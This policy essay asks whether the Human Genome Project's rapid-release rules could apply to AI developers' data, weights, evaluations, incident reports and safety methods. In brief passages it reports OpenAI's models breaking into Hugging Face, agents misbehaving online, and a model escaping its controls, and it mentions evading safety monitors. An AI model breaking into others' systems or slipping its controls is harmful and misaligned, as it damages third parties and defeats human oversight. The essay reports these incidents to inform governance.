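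Anthropic does publish such work when the danger is lower. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because cryptographers were still choosing the new standards. His exception was the possibility that AI would break all the mathematical problems such codes depend on.

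*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also distinguishes disclosing a discovery from doing the research behind it. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports holding back findings that threaten systems in use while others assess and repair the damage. But she opposes slowing the research, because cryptography has become trustworthy largely through decades of open attempts to break it, and because nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

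Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which supports her second point. It also limits what secrecy can achieve, because others may find them too. Restricting the findings makes sense to allow time for repairs, but less so the longer it lasts. The companies have given no date for publication. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could hinder the outside cryptographers whose scrutiny Goldwasser values.

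### A 24-hour rule applied to AI

The effects of a daily release rule for AI would depend heavily on what developers had to release. Nobody can take back any of the items below once others have copied them, but the harm from a mistake lasts longer for some items than for others.

| Item | Who gains | Possible misuse | After a mistaken release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Researchers and smaller developers | Exposing private information; training dangerous models | Private information stays exposed |
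| Model weights | Anyone with the computing power to run them | Whatever the model can do without its safeguards | Copies keep working |
| Evaluation results | Governments, users and other developers | Little from scores; more from details of dangerous tests | Scores go out of date, but leaked test questions spoil the test |
| Incident reports | Victims and other developers | Repeating an attack before anyone has blocked it | The danger falls once others fix the weakness |
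| Safety methods | All developers and their users | Learning how to evade a safeguard | Developers can change the safeguard, at some cost |

Training data varies too much for one rule on sharing. Measurements of cells, like those the Virtual Biology Initiative plans to publish, could be released daily with little risk once someone has checked them. Medical records could not be released this way, and a developer that trains a model on them may have to withhold its weights too, as the NIH now requires for models trained on controlled genomic data. A day is also too short to check a large collection of web text for private details.

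Applying the rule to the weights of the most capable models would be reckless. Developers save copies of a model repeatedly during training, and these copies are the nearest equivalent to the HGP's unfinished assemblies. Releasing each one within a day would make it public before anyone had tested it properly. Developers could still release a model that adds little to those already available, after testing it and with no fixed deadline.

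Evaluation results are a better candidate, and rival companies have already shared them. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the two companies ran safety tests on each other's public models in summer 2025 and both published the results in August. But Olson's objection that a day is too short for checking applies here too. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A deadline of a few weeks would allow time to check the results and remove dangerous details, and the results would still come out far sooner than in a journal.

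A 24-hour deadline seems about right only for incident reports, provided that the first report is private. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs another committee of the British parliament, asked the government what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate. A developer could warn the victim and the authorities within a day, then publish a full account once they had closed the security gap. Anthropic and OpenAI took the first of these steps with their cryptography findings.

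Sharing safety methods would benefit almost everyone, including the developer that shares them, since an accident at a careless rival could harm that developer's users too. The 24-hour deadline in the Bermuda Principles would be hard to apply, because a team may work on a safety method for months before knowing whether it works, whereas a sequence assembly is finished at a definite moment. A clearer deadline would be the release of the first model that uses the method. Developers could still hold back details that would help someone evade a monitor, such as the exact wording that triggers it.

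## Who could make AI developers share

A deadline for sharing incident reports or safety methods would achieve little unless someone could hold AI developers to it. The Bermuda Principles had the same weakness at first, because they bound nobody. Yet within about three years, labs in all six countries normally released human sequence before publication, mostly because of who funded the work.

### How two funders enforced the Principles

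The NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so laboratories that wanted to take part had few other sources of money. The Trust made release a condition of its grants in 1996. The NIH attached a similar condition to a group of pilot grants that April, but it asked only for release "as rapidly as possible" and did not specify 24 hours until the following year. Olson and Adams, two of the rule's best-known critics, received pilot grants, according to Maxson Jones and colleagues. The NIH could stop funding grantees who withheld data, so it did not have to change the critics' minds.

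The large centres had some power of their own. The meeting's organisers later recalled that these centres would "just roll over" any laboratory that refused to cooperate. Aristides Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's part of the project, doubted the value of nightly release but thought the NIH "could have very easily ignored us" if he had protested. The department was complying by 1998, though it never issued a formal policy.

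American law limited what the funders could demand. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and other grantees can keep the rights to inventions they make with federal money, so neither agency could forbid them to seek patents. The NIH could have claimed an exception to the Act, but never did. Instead, it told grantees that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting and that the agency would watch for attempts to patent large blocks of it. The grantees seem to have complied.

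### Germany, Japan, France and China

The two funders had no authority over foreign ministries, but they could influence who counted as a member of the HGP. The first test of this was Germany, whose research ministry launched a genome programme in 1995. Critics soon complained that German industry was not contributing, and the ministry then invited eight drug and chemical companies to form a consortium. The consortium paid for a patenting and licensing agency and in return got early access to the programme's data. A laboratory could keep a sequence confidential for up to six months, after which the companies had three months of privileged access before the data became public. The ministry believed these terms matched ordinary practice in genetics, and Maxson Jones and colleagues agree.

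At the second Bermuda meeting, early in 1997, delegates objected to the German policy "in the strongest possible terms", fearing that it would undermine early release elsewhere and lead other centres to sequence the same DNA again. The ministry informally suspended the companies' access in March. On 21 March, Collins and Patrinos sent a letter warning that if the restrictions continued, Germany would not be participating in the HGP. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing laboratories, threatened to turn down his grant of about $12 million unless he could publish immediately. The ministry invited the leading Americans and Britons to a meeting in Bonn in May, but none of them came.

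By the third Bermuda meeting, in February 1998, the ministry had formally exempted the sequencing laboratories from the delay. Other laboratories in the German programme kept the old terms until 2004. The ministry later said it could not trace any patent to the arrangement, so Germany may have given up very little.

*Nature* reported at the time that German scientists risked losing access to vital biological material. They would still have had access to the sequence, because it was on public websites. An open project cannot punish outsiders by withholding what it gives to everyone. But Germany stood to lose its place in the most prestigious project in biology.

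In March 1998 a similar letter went to Ken-ichi Matsubara, a senior biologist in Japan who was not running any of the sequencing. At the time, Japanese laboratories had up to three months to report finished sequence to a government agency, which took about another three months to check it before release. That October a new programme began under Yoshiyuki Sakaki, who already followed the Principles, while two other teams finished their grants under the old rules. Japan never adopted the Principles in writing, and Sakaki described a "non-written agreement" with his funder.

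France had no formal policy either. Its national sequencing centre, Genoscope, released its own human sequence daily but could not promise the same for projects it shared with other French laboratories. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accept daily release. China was probably the easiest case, because the other members could set their terms before it joined.

The funders seem to have tolerated slow data release more readily than deliberate restriction. No record suggests that the centres still releasing data quarterly in 1997 received letters like the one sent to Germany.

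### What an outsider could check

The Principles required laboratories to post their data in public, so anyone could look up how much a centre had deposited. From 1997 the delegates compared this with what the centre had promised. The limit on new claims depended on the previous year's releases, so a centre that held data back lost respect and could claim less new territory. Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called the pressure "punishment by public humiliation".

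It was harder to check whether a centre met the daily deadline. A deposit shows when a laboratory released a sequence, but not necessarily when the laboratory produced it. The reasons for a delay could also remain unknown. Collins, Patrinos and Morgan named the one Japanese scientist who seemed to be complying in their letter to Matsubara, but admitted they had failed to learn why the agency was reviewing the data.

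Outsiders can check much less about an AI developer than they could about the HGP's centres. The HGP was sequencing a known set of chromosomes, and its centres declared in advance which regions they would cover, so a missing stretch was obvious. Nobody outside an AI company has a list of the models it has trained, the tests it has run or the accidents it has had. Outsiders can confirm that a company has released a model's weights by downloading them, but they can't tell whether it has kept a better model for itself.

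Training data is hard to check too. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on what they disclose, gave OpenAI no credit for disclosing its main public datasets because the company had not named them. It gave credit for identifying the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can block it. Website owners can check what OpenAI says about that program against their own records, but outsiders have no comparable way to check a list of datasets.

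The public relies largely on luck and goodwill to learn about AI incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, finds that recent cases became known only through independent researchers, government evaluators, and voluntary disclosures by AI companies or their victims. California already requires developers to report some incidents, but state officials said the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the threshold. OpenAI notified the European Union about the break-in, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Gizmodo reported that after researchers found further cases of OpenAI's agents misbehaving online, the company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

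Outside auditors could fill part of this gap. METR's work at Anthropic showed that an auditor can at least tell the public when a company has removed something important. But Anthropic had invited METR, whereas anyone could inspect the HGP's deposits without asking the laboratory.

### Money with conditions

Companies build more than 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford University's *AI Index* (2026). This figure counts models, so it is not directly comparable to the 90% of funding that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust had. Still, most of the AI field, like Celera, does not depend on funders that want open release. Investors have the most financial power over these companies, and they generally profit from exclusivity.

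A government could offer grants or public computing power to developers who agree to share their results. This would work on universities and small laboratories, as it did on HGP grantees, but many universities and small laboratories already want to publish. A company that does not need the grant can simply refuse it. To influence the leading developers, a government would have to offer something they cannot easily buy, such as quick access to electricity or to public medical records. But privacy rules could still limit what developers share, as they do for models trained on the NIH's controlled genomic data.

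Companies have sometimes paid for openness. In 1994 the drug company Merck announced that it would fund Waterston's centre to sequence fragments of human genes and publish them within 48 hours. By August 1995 the centre had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck feared that other companies' broad patents on such fragments would obstruct its own drug research. The sequences were an input to that research, and Merck still expected to sell the drugs. AI companies might pay for shared safety tests or scientific data on the same reasoning, as some are doing in the Virtual Biology Initiative, but many of them would be giving away their product if they shared their models.

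### A "CERN for AI"

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, proposes a larger change in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A growing group of countries and companies would pool their AI work in a civilian project. They would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, and only then develop AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would distribute "distilled" versions (smaller models trained to imitate the large one) around the world.

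The plan would pool effort as the HGP did, but would not adopt its rule on release. Brundage wants the project to be open about how it makes decisions and who can change a model's behaviour, while keeping its weights under the strongest available security. He also suggests experimenting with keeping some technical secrets within individual parts of the project, to limit the damage from a leak. This would answer much of the dual-use objection, although the safety of the distilled models would have to be decided separately.

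Secrecy would also make expulsion a stronger threat than it was in the HGP. A company expelled from Brundage's project would lose access to the best model and the computers that ran it, whereas a country expelled from the HGP could still download the genome. But it would be hard to get the leading developers to join before the project has anything to withhold from them. Brundage says the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that deals with feasibility, especially the incentives of companies and countries. When he describes the steps, he assumes that several major players already intend to cooperate. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust did not have to assume this, because they had the money from the start.

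### Governments and international bodies

The new international World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has no evident power to make anyone share. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it, which China had proposed the year before. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Neither Stan nor the Chinese state news agency names the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

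WAICO's founding agreement commits it to promoting cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These aims do not include a duty to release data or models. By November, China had ratified the agreement and its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to a ministry briefing reported in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). The ministry said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and on helping poorer countries build their own capacity. This could be valuable, but for now WAICO is more like HUGO, which coordinated the genome laboratories, than the NIH, which funded them.

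On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The draft covers running a restricted model on computers overseas, but not foreigners using one through a website or app. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

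The open-source exemption protects what developers have already released. The offer of simplified licensing suggests that a new open-weight model could still need permission if it involved a listed technology. Under the Bermuda Principles, by contrast, release was automatic, and the dispute with Japan was partly about a government agency that checked data before release. The final rules may be looser than the draft, but the draft shows that a government can more easily stop a company from sharing than make it share, since export law already gives officials the power to refuse permission.

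National legislation could do more, because it binds companies whether or not they take public money. Even OpenAI now says voluntary promises are not enough. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory federal testing and incident reporting. He also wants companies to promptly notify, in writing, anyone whose systems their models break into during development. Until Congress acts, OpenAI is supporting state laws and bills on issues such as independent audits.

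None of these measures would force a company to publish its weights, and Lehane warns against "open-weights policy by another name". OpenAI has an obvious interest in that position, but a law requiring companies to publish the weights of their most capable models would be dangerous, and very costly to those companies. Biotechnology investors reacted badly to much less in March 2000, when President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, issued a statement supporting rapid release of raw human sequence. They mistook it for an attack on all gene patents, and the NASDAQ biotechnology index had its second-largest daily fall up to that time. A law that requires incident reports is much easier to defend, and the Hugging Face case suggests that such a law should first lower the threshold for reporting.

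### Voluntary exchange between companies

AI companies have begun to propose rules for themselves. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on international standards. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes three subjects the standards could cover: how far AI is automating AI research, when humans must review that research, and how to classify and report incidents using common levels of severity. A US government centre would organise the work with AI safety institutes in ten other countries, not including China. OpenAI said the standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and that each government would decide whether to put them into law.

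The proposal resembles the 1996 Bermuda statement, which also left each government to decide what to adopt. But no funder is ready to make OpenAI's standards a condition of funding. The standards might still be useful between governments. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address* (Curi, 2026) reported that, the weekend before, American and Chinese officials had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such notices would mean little unless both sides agreed on what counts as a serious incident.

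OpenAI has also set itself a deadline of six to twelve days for disclosing safety incidents, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). That is slower than the Bermuda rule but fast enough to be useful. But the company decides what counts as an incident, and outsiders often cannot tell when it learned of one.

A stronger version would be an industry body with the power to expel members. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are considering one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That authority has power because American law requires most brokers to belong to it, so expulsion can close a business. Without such a law, an AI body could only embarrass a company that left. Aidan Gomez,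 who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His company competes with them, but the worry is reasonable. In the HGP, too, the largest centres could overrule the small ones.

Rivals can sometimes share without any such body. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic published its own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, made the offer even though he thought perplexity was easy to game and missed much of what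 makes a model capable.

This response was quick, useful and voluntary. But perplexity depends on the text used for the test, and an outsider without access to the models cannot repeat the measurement. HGP centres checked one another's raw data. AI companies could do something similar without releasing any weights, by letting an independent tester run the same private text through all their models.

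### The HGP's rivalries

A supporter of the comparison could point out that the HGP also faced national and commercial rivalry and still held together. Germany and France wanted their research to produce patents, and other members suspected that Japan did too. Some officials at the Department of Energy considered working with Celera in 1998, until the Wellcome Trust found out. Branscomb recalled that some of the American political support for the Principles at first depended on getting foreign governments to comply. National rivalry therefore gave the funders a reason to insist on a common rule, as did the race with Celera.

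But the HGP's members also needed one another. They divided the genome between them, and each country got the whole sequence in return for doing part of it. A company can train an AI model without a rival doing part of the work. The HGP also never persuaded Celera to adopt its data-release rule. It could finish the sequence without Celera's cooperation, but AI development has no comparable end point.

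The reply is more convincing for incident reports and common tests. A company that learns how a rival's model escaped its controls can check its own models for the same fault, so each can benefit from the other's reports. A company also gives up far less by sharing a report than by giving away a model. The German ministry gave up its companies' privileged access when keeping it threatened the country's place in the HGP. An AI developer might similarly agree to share its incident reports if its government, insurers or largest customers refused to deal with companies that hid them.
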